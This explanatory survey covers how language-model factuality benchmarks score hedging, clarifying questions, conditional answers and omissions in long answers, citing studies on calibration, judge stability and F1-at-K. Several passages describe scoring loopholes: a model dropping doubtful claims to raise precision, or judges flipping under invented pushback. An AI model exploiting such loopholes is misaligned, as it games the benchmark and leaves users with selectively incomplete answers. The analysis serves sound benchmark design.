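*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) compared error rates directly. It tested five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions. Each model received every question twice, once in full and once with a key detail missing. The prompt asked only for an accurate and concise answer, so any hedging was unprompted. Two people graded the answers and coded the wording as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", or a plain statement) or assertive ("definitely").

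Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so the models' hedges were informative. The gap of about 24 points doesn't seem to come from mixing complete and incomplete questions, because the figures for complete questions alone imply error rates of about 64% and 35%.

Even so, the AUROC was only 0.56. The models hedged about 17% of their answers, including 24.7% of the wrong ones and 11.1% of the right ones. The share of errors without a hedge was 75.3% overall and ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

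The coding may make the hedges look slightly less informative than they were, since an answer with "likely" counted as unhedged. The raters' initial agreement on the wording was also low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.498. After rereading the definitions and scoring that column again, they agreed on all 359 responses that both had coded. This shows that two people can apply the same rule, but other people might still classify the wording differently.

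*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* tested more models, including proprietary ones, on SimpleQA. It compared an ordinary prompt with one that told the model to hedge when uncertain, and with one that asked for a numerical confidence. These are some of the AUROC values:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to hedge | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
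| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

With the ordinary prompt, most of these models have an AUROC close to 0.5. GPT-5-mini's is higher on SimpleQA, but this may have more to do with abstaining than with hedging. It abstains on about half of the questions, and the calculation treats an abstention as an answer with zero confidence. On NQ-Open, an easier set of questions, its AUROC was 0.54.

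Claude Sonnet 4 improved greatly when told to hedge, so it must have had information about which answers were doubtful that its ordinary wording did not convey. GPT-5 hardly improved, but its numerical confidence ratings were far more informative than its hedges, while the reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 4. Asking for a number is not a general solution either. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94%, regardless of how good the explanations were.

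The prompt affects hedging so much that a benchmark should specify whether it tests how the model hedges under an ordinary prompt, which is what most users will see, or how well it can hedge when instructed to.

Training can make some of that ability show in ordinary answers. The same researchers estimated how uncertain Qwen3-8B was by sampling ten answers to each question, then trained it on sentences that expressed matching levels of doubt. Its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on NQ-Open, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA.

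*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* edits a model's answers without changing the model. The system estimates how likely an answer is to be right, corrects that estimate using questions with known answers, and looks up hedges that readers associate with the corrected figure. A second model then rewrites the answer with those hedges. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% when the questions used for the correction came from the same benchmark, and by 12% to 62% when they came from a different one. As Model B illustrates, lower calibration error alone does not show that the new hedges distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

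### Matching the model's own uncertainty

In another 2024 paper, *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona and colleagues compared a model's hedges with its own uncertainty instead of with the truth. A model that gives a different name each time someone repeats a question is unsure, even if each answer sounds certain.

Eikema and colleagues set out how the measure works. The researchers sample many answers to the same question. The model's confidence in a claim is the share of those answers that do not contradict it, and a judge model rates how decisive the claim sounds, also from 0 to 1. The response's faithfulness is:

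faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

A model that is confident on most questions could score well by always sounding certain. Yona and colleagues therefore sorted responses into ten bands by confidence and weighted the bands equally. A model that always sounds certain then scores about 1 in the top band, about 0 in the bottom band and 0.5 overall.

Eikema and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored 0.52 or 0.53, barely better than always sounding certain. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores to between 0.55 and 0.59, while training them on answers with hedges that matched their uncertainty raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79. The training lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 points in the one model checked for this.

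In one example, the original 13-billion-parameter model was asked who directed *Two of Us* and named Bruce Beresford without hedging. When told to express uncertainty, it named John Henderson, cited IMDb and added that it couldn't be certain. After training, it replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley was the director. That may accurately reflect the model's confidence, but taken literally it means that somebody else probably directed the film. A grader like SimpleQA's would have to decide whether the model had offered Elsley as its answer.

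Faithfulness is also a different goal from informing the reader about the truth. If a model has learned a popular misconception and repeats it every time, stating it confidently is perfectly faithful. This is a serious gap for a factuality benchmark, because such errors would carry no hedge. The difference between the two goals may also explain why Yona and colleagues were more pessimistic about prompting than *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, which compared hedges with right and wrong answers, though the two studies also used different models.

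Both approaches assume that the model uses words such as "perhaps" as people do. A model might instead use them consistently but in its own way, for example by saying "perhaps" only when its confidence is high. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence across the sentences that contained it, again measuring confidence by whether repeated answers agreed. They then used that average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

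The predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average when the new sentences came from the same dataset, and by 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from a different one. So the same hedge could mean different things in different subjects, even when the same model used it.

The order of the hedges, from most to least confident, was more stable between datasets, but largely because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the expressions. Removing it lowered the correlation between datasets from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it made no difference for Qwen3-1.7B. For most of the models, then, whether a sentence has a hedge is more dependable than which hedge it has. This favours comparing hedged claims with unhedged ones over assigning a precise probability to each phrase.

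### Probability placed on "I don't know"

A benchmark can use the probabilities a model gives to each possible response instead of interpreting the model's words. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (Burns, 2025) does this for multiple-choice questions that include "I don't know" as an option. Burns uses "hedging" to mean how a model spreads its probability, not how it words its response.

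Here are two models that both give a 40% probability to C, the right answer:

| | A | B | C (right) | D | I don't know | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 31% | 27% | 40% | 1% | 1% | −0.19 |
| Second model | 15% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 39% | +0.12 |

Accuracy treats the models the same if it looks only at the probability of the right answer. Burns argues that the first is more dangerous, because nearly all its remaining probability is on wrong answers. The Distributional Correctness Score in the last column separates them:

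score = (probability of the right answer − total probability of wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know")

The score runs from −1 for complete confidence in a wrong answer to +1 for complete confidence in the right one, and complete confidence in "I don't know" scores 0. When right and wrong answers have equal weight, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 50% confident. A benchmark can raise this threshold by giving wrong answers more weight.

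Burns adapted 12 existing benchmarks and tested six models. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The best model reached only 0.19 on its strongest benchmark, where its accuracy was 67.8%.

The first half of the formula accounts for most of the difference between the two models' scores in this example. A simpler benchmark could sample many answers from each model and give +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". The first model would average −0.19 and the second +0.19. Burns's extra factor moves the second score closer to zero because that model is so unsure.

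The score also doesn't encourage a model to report honest probabilities. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is 60% confident in one. If it assigns 60% to that answer and 40% to the other, its expected score is 0.04. If it assigns 100% to that answer, its expected score is 0.20. Burns says the score is meant to encourage trustworthy behaviour, whereas proper scoring rules are meant to elicit accurate probabilities. The score is better suited to the choice between answering and abstaining than to rewarding a model for expressing degrees of doubt.

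Researchers also can't use the method without access to a model's probabilities. Many companies don't release them, and the cloud service that Sadi and colleagues used returned empty values on every call. Users don't see the probabilities either, so a model could assign 39% to "I don't know" and still show them a plain, confident answer.

### Whether judges can rate hedging

If a benchmark scores hedging by asking a judge model how much a response hedges, the result depends on whether that judge is stable. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, challenged the verdicts of nine models on several tasks. In one of them, the models judged how much responses to political prompts hedged, either with a yes-or-no verdict or on a scale from 1 to 5. Here is how often their verdicts changed under continued pushback:

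| Pushback | Yes or no | Scale of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 11.9% | 12.9% |
| A counterargument | 30.1% | 11.3% |
| An appeal to expert authority | 39.1% | 16.1% |
| An invented claim that other reviewers disagree | 54.0% | 31.6% |
| A second model that adapts its arguments | 64.0% | 71.9% |

On the 1-to-5 scale, only a move of two points or more counted as a change. The choice of judge mattered even more. Averaged over all kinds of pushback, GPT-5.2 kept 88.5% of its yes-or-no verdicts on hedging, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet kept 12.5%.

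These high figures are less relevant to benchmarks, where a grader normally gives one verdict and nobody argues with it. A more relevant test involved repeating the same request, adding meaningless text to the prompt or changing the order of the arguments. Verdicts then changed only 2% to 9% of the time, averaged over all the tasks, even though *Jagged Judges* deliberately used borderline cases. The paper is therefore good evidence that arguments can sway a judge of hedging, but weak evidence that ordinary, one-shot ratings of hedging are unstable.

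A more basic problem is deciding what the rating should mean. Sadi and colleagues' human raters disagreed at first even though they had written definitions and nobody was pressuring them. Results are better on narrower tasks. When Eikema and colleagues compared GPT-5's ratings of decisiveness with human labels on 100 answers, the rank correlation was 0.92. Liu and Cohan checked 300 samples by hand and found that their extraction model had caught every hedge, and that 97% of the hedges it marked were real. Models seem to be good at finding hedges and ranking them by strength, at least in short answers. Whether a response hedges too much is harder to judge because it depends on what the reader needs.

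Comparing error rates avoids that judgement. A program or model finds the hedges, a grader marks each answer right or wrong, and the benchmark reports separate error rates for hedged and unhedged answers. Mistakes in finding the hedges do less harm here if they are unrelated to whether the answer is right, because they only make the two error rates look more alike. They can hide an informative hedge but won't make an uninformative one look informative. Somebody still has to decide which words, such as "likely", count as hedges, but a benchmark can publish that list in advance.

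A benchmark could also use outcomes to get the probabilities for a Brier score. It could measure how often answers with each wording are right on half of its questions, then use those rates as the stated probabilities on the other half. But the rates might not carry over to other subjects, given what Liu and Cohan found. This method could also give a good score to a model whose wording misleads people. If the model's answers with "perhaps" were right 90% of the time, the benchmark would treat "perhaps" as meaning 90%, while an ordinary reader would still doubt those answers.

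All of this requires a correct answer to compare with. The political prompts in *Jagged Judges* had none, so scoring hedging on such questions still depends on someone's rating.

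## Conditional answers and requests for clarification

Some questions have several right answers because they leave out a detail. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film.

A model that detects that a question could refer to either of two films can give a conditional answer, either by choosing one film and stating the assumption or by answering for each. It can also request clarification. This gives no answer, but it differs from "I don't know" because the model may be able to answer for either film once the user specifies which one.

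SimpleQA's writers tried to avoid ambiguous questions, but Wei and colleagues list ambiguity among the most common faults left in the benchmark. An example is a question that asks for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. They also found a question about an exhibition that showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce in both 2014 and 2015.

### One question under three grading schemes

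Benchmarks label these responses in different ways. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) use a grader model that decides only whether a response abstains. They told it to count as abstention both a request for clarification and a response that acknowledges the ambiguity and then answers every reading of the question.

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to robots that answer questions about a home from video. A typical ambiguous question in its benchmark, AbstainEQA, is "What is on the white cabinet?" when the home has several white cabinets. The grader also counts a request for clarification as abstention, but not an answer that assumes one interpretation and adds a disclaimer.

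SimpleQA's grader has no label for requests for clarification. Its instructions put "I need more context about which Obama you are talking about" under "not attempted", alongside "I don't know".

The table applies the three sets of instructions to the Jungle Book question. It assumes that SimpleQA's reference answer would be Sterling Holloway.

| Response | AbstentionBench | AbstainEQA | SimpleQA |
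|---|---|---|---|
| "Sterling Holloway." | Not abstention | Not abstention | Correct |
| "Assuming you mean the 1967 film, Sterling Holloway." | Probably abstention | Not abstention | Correct |
| "It depends on the film: Sterling Holloway in 1967, Scarlett Johansson in 2016." | Abstention | Probably not abstention | Probably correct |
| "Do you mean the 1967 film or the 2016 film?" | Abstention | Abstention | Not attempted |

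Three of these labels are uncertain. AbstentionBench's instructions describe a non-abstention as a single answer with no disclaimer about ambiguity, so a stated assumption probably counts as abstention. Under AbstainEQA's main rule, a response with any candidate answer is not an abstention, even if it offers several, but a later part of the same prompt accepts a response that states the ambiguity without choosing. Under SimpleQA's rules, the response with both names contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it, though a grader could mistake the second name for another guess.

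The labels matter because both abstention benchmarks treat abstention as the right response to an ambiguous question. Naming both actors therefore counts as a success on AbstentionBench and probably as a failure on AbstainEQA. AbstentionBench's grader also ignores accuracy when it assigns the label, so a model could swap the two actors and still succeed.

SimpleQA does check the name, but only against the film the question's writer had in mind. If the reference answer were Scarlett Johansson, "Assuming you mean the 1967 film, Sterling Holloway" would be incorrect, even though it is true. A wrong name is still incorrect if the response hedges or asks for more details. For example, the grader's instructions label a response "incorrect" when it suggests Betsy and Olivia as Obama's children and then recommends clarifying further.

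Researchers disagree about whether questions with several answers belong in an abstention benchmark. Kirichenko and colleagues included questions that don't specify a country but left out a set that doesn't specify a time, because questions without a time usually have several answers rather than none. The Jungle Book question also has several answers, as presumably do many questions that don't specify a country.

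The six models that Wu and colleagues tested abstained on at most 10.6% of the questions in which a description fitted several objects, while people abstained on 88.6%. The scoring affects how to read these figures. If a description fitted several cabinets, a model that stated which one it meant would count as failing to abstain, just like a model that never noticed the others.

Human raters can have the same trouble. Sadi and colleagues found that their two raters marked many requests for missing information as incorrect, although the written rules called for "abstained". Both raters made this mistake on all 19 such replies that they both rated, so their high agreement on correctness (a Cohen's kappa of 0.853) did not reveal the error. The researchers later changed 247 labels to "abstained", 238 of them on questions with a missing detail.

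### How often models ask or state an assumption

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models that recognize an ambiguous question also ask for clarification. They used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search questions in which annotators marked the ambiguous ones and rewrote them into clear versions. The sample included 575 ambiguous questions. Ten models answered each question and, in a separate test, judged whether it was ambiguous.

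Here are the results for six of the models without any supporting documents:

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged clear | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 38.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 94.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 69.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
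| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 38.4% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 31.8% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

(The paper's text gives the Claude models as version 3.5, though one of its appendix tables lists version 4.5.)

For each of the ten models, between 0.2% and 4.9% of ambiguous questions prompted a clarifying question. Supplying Wikipedia passages lowered this rate for most models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that models take the passages as a sign that the question is answerable.

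There is strong evidence that models rarely ask for clarification, but weaker evidence that they know when to ask. GPT-4o recognized most of the ambiguous questions partly because it called most questions ambiguous, including 62% of the clear ones. With ambiguous and clear questions weighted equally, the ten models' accuracy ranged from 51% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the apparent mistakes may be due to wrong labels in AmbigQA, since its annotators missed some readings.

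Asking for clarification more often isn't necessarily better. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most, but it did so slightly more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked less often, and almost only about ambiguous questions.

Su and Cardie's labels also don't distinguish conditional answers from plain ones. A judge model recorded whether each response refused, answered or asked a question, and a response could do more than one of these. "Sterling Holloway in 1967, Scarlett Johansson in 2016" would count as a plain answer because it doesn't refuse or ask anything. Some of the models that didn't ask may therefore have told the user about the ambiguity in another way.

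Sadi and colleagues looked for stated assumptions in models' answers to versions of their questions that lacked a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of these prompts and answered the other 471. Only 27 of those answers, or 5.7%, stated an assumption or noted that something was missing. A program found them by searching for particular phrases, so it may have missed some, but probably not enough to change the finding that such answers were rare.

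When the detail was missing from the question, the error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The share of wrong answers that included a hedge went from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. A reader would have had little indication that the model was guessing what the question meant.

However, not all of the 52.0% are false statements. The raters used the same reference answers for both versions, so a model that took "this chief" to mean Sitting Bull and replied "Lakota" would be marked wrong. This makes it more valuable for a model to state its assumption, because "Lakota, if you mean Sitting Bull" is true and lets the user see the misunderstanding.

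The models in this study asked for clarification far more often than those in Su and Cardie's, probably in large part because "this chief" is obviously incomplete. The Jungle Book question looks complete, and detecting its ambiguity requires recalling that there are two films. The studies also used different models and prompts.

### When the model knows only one reading

Whether a model can notice an ambiguity depends on what it knows. Tang and colleagues distinguish the answers that a question allows from the ones that a particular model can give. They base the right response on the second number:

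| Correct answers the model can give | Right response |
|---|---|
| None | Abstain |
| One | Answer |
| Two or more | Clarify |

A model should clarify if it can answer for both films, and answer "Scarlett Johansson" if it can answer only for the 2016 film. To find out which answers a model can give, Tang and colleagues ask it each clear version of a question ten times. They count the answer as known if at least 90% of its responses match the reference.

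They also built a method, CircleClar, that estimates this without reference answers. The model is prompted six times to list every plausible answer. For each candidate, it writes a clear question that should have that answer, then answers the question ten times. The method keeps the candidate if it is the most common response and appears at least 60% of the time. A model that proposes Sterling Holloway but doesn't reliably name him when asked "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?" probably doesn't know that reading.

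CircleClar chose between answering, clarifying and abstaining better than the alternatives in most tests. Putting the rule in the prompt for the model to apply brought little consistent improvement over a general instruction to clarify when necessary. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss false beliefs, because a model can repeat them as consistently as true ones.

The scheme is fair to the model because it doesn't require a choice between readings the model can't identify, but it is less fair to the user. Someone who meant the 1967 film gets "Scarlett Johansson" with no sign that the answer is about another film. Answering "In the 2016 film, Scarlett Johansson" would prevent that, and the model needs information about only one film to do so.

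The scheme also makes no provision for a model that knows there were two films but remembers only one cast. Tang and colleagues count only readings that the model can answer, so they would want a plain answer here too. But the most helpful response would be "Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film, but I don't know about the 1967 one". A benchmark that uses this scheme should therefore accept a stated assumption wherever it accepts a plain answer, if the assumption is relevant.

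### Grading each branch

A benchmark that rewards conditional answers has to check their content, and its grader should check each condition together with its answer. *ConditionalQA* (2021), a reading comprehension dataset, includes a score of this kind, and answers that don't need conditions should be given without them. *CondAmbigQA* (2025) scores the conditions and the answers separately, along with the difference between the number of answers given and the number expected. If its grader compared only the answers, a response that paired them with the wrong conditions could get full marks, so the grader also has to check whether each answer fits its condition.

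Benchmark designers must then decide how many branches are enough. Tang and colleagues tried several standards, from requiring at least two correct answers, with extra ones allowed, to requiring exactly the set of answers that the model knows. Requiring an answer for every possible reading would be harsh, because a low score would mostly reflect gaps in knowledge. Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions had 4.3 clear versions on average. GPT-4.1 got 55.0% of those versions right but answered all of them correctly for only 21.4% of the ambiguous questions.

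When a question has many readings, it seems more reasonable to require two correct branches and no false ones. Some questions don't suit a list. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a user whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone and who asks how much to give her. The answer "5 mg for each kilogram she weighs" covers every possible weight, which no list could do.

The condition must also match a real ambiguity, or a model could invent a condition for any question. Tang and colleagues' definition of a valid clarification works well as a test. The added condition must leave only one answer, that answer must be a correct answer to the original question, and conditions that lead to the same answer count as one.

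They used this test to correct AmbigQA by hand. "Is red bell pepper a fruit or vegetable?" passed because the botanical and culinary answers differ. "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" failed because "latest" already specifies the time, so adding a year changes the question. The original annotators had split it into versions for 2014, 2016 and 2017. For "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?", the annotators had written six versions with only two answers: Jim Steinman as writer and producer, and Bonnie Tyler as the original singer.

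The corrections also added readings that the annotators had missed. A grader that rejects every unlisted branch will sometimes penalize a model for a correct branch that is missing from the answer key, so somebody should check the unlisted branches that several models give.

### Clear questions as controls

A benchmark needs clear questions as well as ambiguous ones. If every question is ambiguous, it can't detect needless branching, however carefully it grades the branches. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, use both kinds of request in training, rewarding models for covering the valid answers when a request is ambiguous and for avoiding spurious answers when it is clear.

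The best controls ask about the same facts as the ambiguous questions. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) describes how to make them with two models. One finds underspecified questions in existing benchmarks, and the other rewrites them to remove the ambiguity. The second model is given the reference answer, which keeps the intended answer the same, but the rewritten question could hint at it.

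Needless branching seems to be a risk when a prompt encourages models to look for alternatives. Tang and colleagues asked models to list all plausible answers to 100 clear questions. GPT-5.4-mini produced exactly the right set for 59% of them, and CircleClar's check raised this to 80%. GPT-5.5 did so for 84% with or without the check. Some failures were wrong answers rather than extra ones, but the check improved GPT-5.4-mini's results by removing candidates.

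### Grading a clarifying question

Requests for clarification need similar checks. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which deals with questions about images, scores a request 1 if the user's reply would settle the answer, 0.5 if it would settle only part of the ambiguity, and 0 if it would make no difference. "Which film do you mean?" would earn 1 for the Jungle Book question, while "Do you mean the snake or the bear?" would earn 0.

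A model that asks a good clarifying question may still be unable to answer once the user replies. For example, it might ask which of two films the user means but be unable to name the actor in either, in which case it should have abstained. The benchmark should therefore reply to the question and grade the final answer. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes tests that do this and also record how often the model asks another question after it has everything it needs. For a set of tasks without reference answers, the same paper reports how often models ask about vague tasks and how often they respond directly to clear ones. A model that always asks would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

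Final accuracy alone is not enough to score a model that can ask for clarification, because the model can reach the right answer after several pointless questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) compared models and found that those with high accuracy did not always ask useful questions and stop in time.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) penalizes wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. It divides the penalty for an irrelevant question by a factor of about 2 to 3 for every detail still missing, so early ones are penalized less. With a factor of 2 and three details missing, an irrelevant question receives an eighth of the full penalty. This is meant to avoid pushing models towards assumptions when they have little information about what the user wants.

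### A model that always writes "it depends"

A model that answers every question with "it depends" is a useful test of these rules. Suppose a benchmark has 50 ambiguous questions with two readings each and 50 clear ones, and every model tested has all the facts needed to answer them. A response to an ambiguous question scores the share of readings for which it gives both the condition and the right answer. A response to a clear question earns the point only if it gives the right answer without inventing a condition.

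| What the model does | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | Average | Ambiguous questions that AbstentionBench's grader would count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives one answer and no condition | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| States one assumption if the question is ambiguous | 50% | 100% | 75% | Probably 100% |
| Answers each reading if the question is ambiguous | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
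| Gives two branches for every question | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Writes only "it depends" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A bare "it depends" scores zero under these rules because it gives no conditional answer to check. A model that gives two conditional answers to every question scores higher, but only as high as one that never mentions an ambiguity. That seems right, since neither model adjusts its response to the question.

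The result depends on the penalty for an invented branch. ConditionalQA uses a milder one, multiplying the score by e^(1 − m/n) when a response gives m answers and the reference has only n, so a response with one right answer and one extra scores 37%. With that penalty, the model that gives two branches for every question would average 68%, well ahead of the model that always gives one answer.

Scores also depend on the share of ambiguous questions, so a benchmark should report results for ambiguous and clear questions separately. In Su and Cardie's sample, 57.5% of the questions were ambiguous. With the same mix and two readings per question, the model that always branches would score 57.5% under the strict rules, and the one that never does would score 42.5%.

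## Omission in long answers

A broad request, such as one for a biography of Amelia Earhart, leaves a model to decide which facts to include. The answer might contain 40 claims, a few of them wrong, so a single label of correct or incorrect reveals little about it. A model that is unsure of Earhart's date of birth can also leave it out and write about her flights, rather than guess or admit ignorance, and the omission won't look like an error.

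### Scoring claim by claim

Most benchmarks for long answers split a response into separate claims and check each one. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, give the example "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897", which makes claims about her nationality, profession and date of birth. One model does the splitting. Another looks for evidence for each claim, on Wikipedia or through a search engine, and labels the claim supported or not supported. FActScore, a widely used method that Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, then reports precision:

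precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

The score depends on how finely the grader divides an answer into claims. If the grader treated the Earhart sentence as one claim, a wrong date would make the whole sentence wrong, whereas splitting it into three claims leaves two supported. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) points out that whole sentences can mix supported and unsupported information, while the smallest possible claims often lack the context needed to check them. The paper uses claims of intermediate size.

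Precision depends only on what the response states, however finely the grader splits the text. Suppose a model could state ten claims and assigns a 95% probability of being correct to eight and 50% to the other two. If those probabilities are accurate, its expected precision is 86% with all ten claims and 95% without the doubtful two. Dropping any claim with a below-average probability raises the expected score, so the safest strategy is to state only the most probable claim.

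### Recall at K and F1 at K

Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind SimpleQA) proposed a remedy in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They chose a number K of supported claims that a full answer should contain. If S is the number of supported claims in the response, then:

recall at K = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall at K ÷ (precision + recall at K)

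F1 at K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at K, so it is low if either one is low. A response with no supported claims scores zero.

A 5-claim answer with no errors has a precision of 1.0, and a 40-claim answer with 4 errors has a precision of 0.9. If K is 40, the short answer's recall is 5/40, or 0.125, and its F1 is 0.22. The long answer has 36 supported claims, so its recall and F1 are both 0.9.

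That result depends on K, as a third answer with 20 correct claims helps to show:

| Answer | Precision | F1 at K = 5 | F1 at K = 20 | F1 at K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 claims, no errors | 100% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 20 claims, no errors | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 40 claims, 4 errors | 90% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The 20-claim answer scores higher than the 40-claim answer for any K up to 22, and lower from 23 onwards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes K as the number of supported facts that a user wants, but benchmarks can rarely determine that number. *VERISCORE* (2024) sets K for each subject area to the median number of facts in the tested models' responses. Adding several long-winded models to the comparison would therefore raise K and lower a concise model's score, even though its answers hadn't changed. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026),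 in *Beyond Precision*, object to this method because the right number of facts depends on the question and the level of detail requested, not on what other models write.

F1 at K also restores some of the incentive to guess. For a response with n claims, of which S are supported and S is at most K, the score equals 2S ÷ (n + K). Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. The 20-claim answer has an F1 of 0.67 when K is 40, so any extra claim with a better than one-in-three chance of being right raises its expected score. Once a response has K supported claims, an extra claim can raise the score only by raising precision.

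Another weakness is that all supported claims count equally. A biography could reach K with a list of minor awards and never mention what the person was known for.

### Checking against a complete list

To measure whether an answer includes the facts that matter, a benchmark needs a list of them. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) used Formula 1 racing, where public timing data makes such a list possible. The models received the data and had to explain a decision, such as a driver's attempt to gain a place by changing tyres before a rival. For that kind of decision, the list contains the lap on which each driver stopped, the type of move, whether it worked and how much time it gained. Recall is the share of listed facts that the response states correctly, with no need to choose K.

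Here are the results for answers in Portuguese:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 4.3 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 6.4 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 4.6 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 5.3 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 11.7 |

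The models' ranking by F1 is the exact reverse of their ranking by precision. This reversal is not very robust, since grok-4.3 leads gpt-5.5 on precision by only 0.001. In English, grok-4.3 was second on precision and first on F1. But the most precise model did not have the highest F1 in any of the three languages tested, and the same was true when Santillana repeated the experiment with weather forecasts.

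Santillana also tested whether the models left facts out because nobody had asked for them. It reran five of the models with a new prompt that included an instruction to state every fact the data supported. Their average recall in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Two models improved, including gemini-2.5-pro, which rose from 0.47 to 0.56, but grok-4.3 fell from 0.84 to 0.27.

It is hard to see why asking a model for every fact would make it leave out most of them. The scoring may be partly responsible. Santillana warns that when the model that extracted the claims hit its usage limits, failed extractions could count as zero, which briefly reversed one of the rankings. It isn't clear whether this affected the test discussed here. The result is decent evidence that asking for completeness doesn't reliably produce it, but weak evidence that asking makes answers less complete.

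Complete answers did not have to be long. After training on example explanations, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached a recall of 0.97 in English with 5.6 claims per answer, while grok-4.3, without this training, reached 0.84 with 8.9. However, the training examples came from templates that state the key facts, so the small model had in effect learned what the list contained. Santillana acknowledges that the model might do worse on other kinds of explanation.

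A complete list also covers only certain kinds of fact. In one case, a model named a driver's teammate as "Verstappen" and described the effect on his title fight, although neither was in the data. The response received a perfect precision score because the grader had no category for such claims. The study didn't use human raters either, and its scores correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of a separate judge model.

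### Giving important facts more weight

Most subjects have no official list of facts, so Jafari and colleagues build one from documents. Their system retrieves pages about the question, extracts the facts and merges duplicates. A judge model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. The system rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, with adjustable weights, to get the fact's importance. Recall becomes:

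weighted recall = total importance of the facts included ÷ total importance of all facts

For example, suppose that a short list for Earhart has three facts:

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was an aviator | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| Her date of birth | 4 | 4 | 1.50 |
| The name of a school she attended | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

A biography that leaves out either the date or the school has an ordinary recall of 67%, but its weighted recall is 60% if it leaves out the date and 93% if it leaves out the school.

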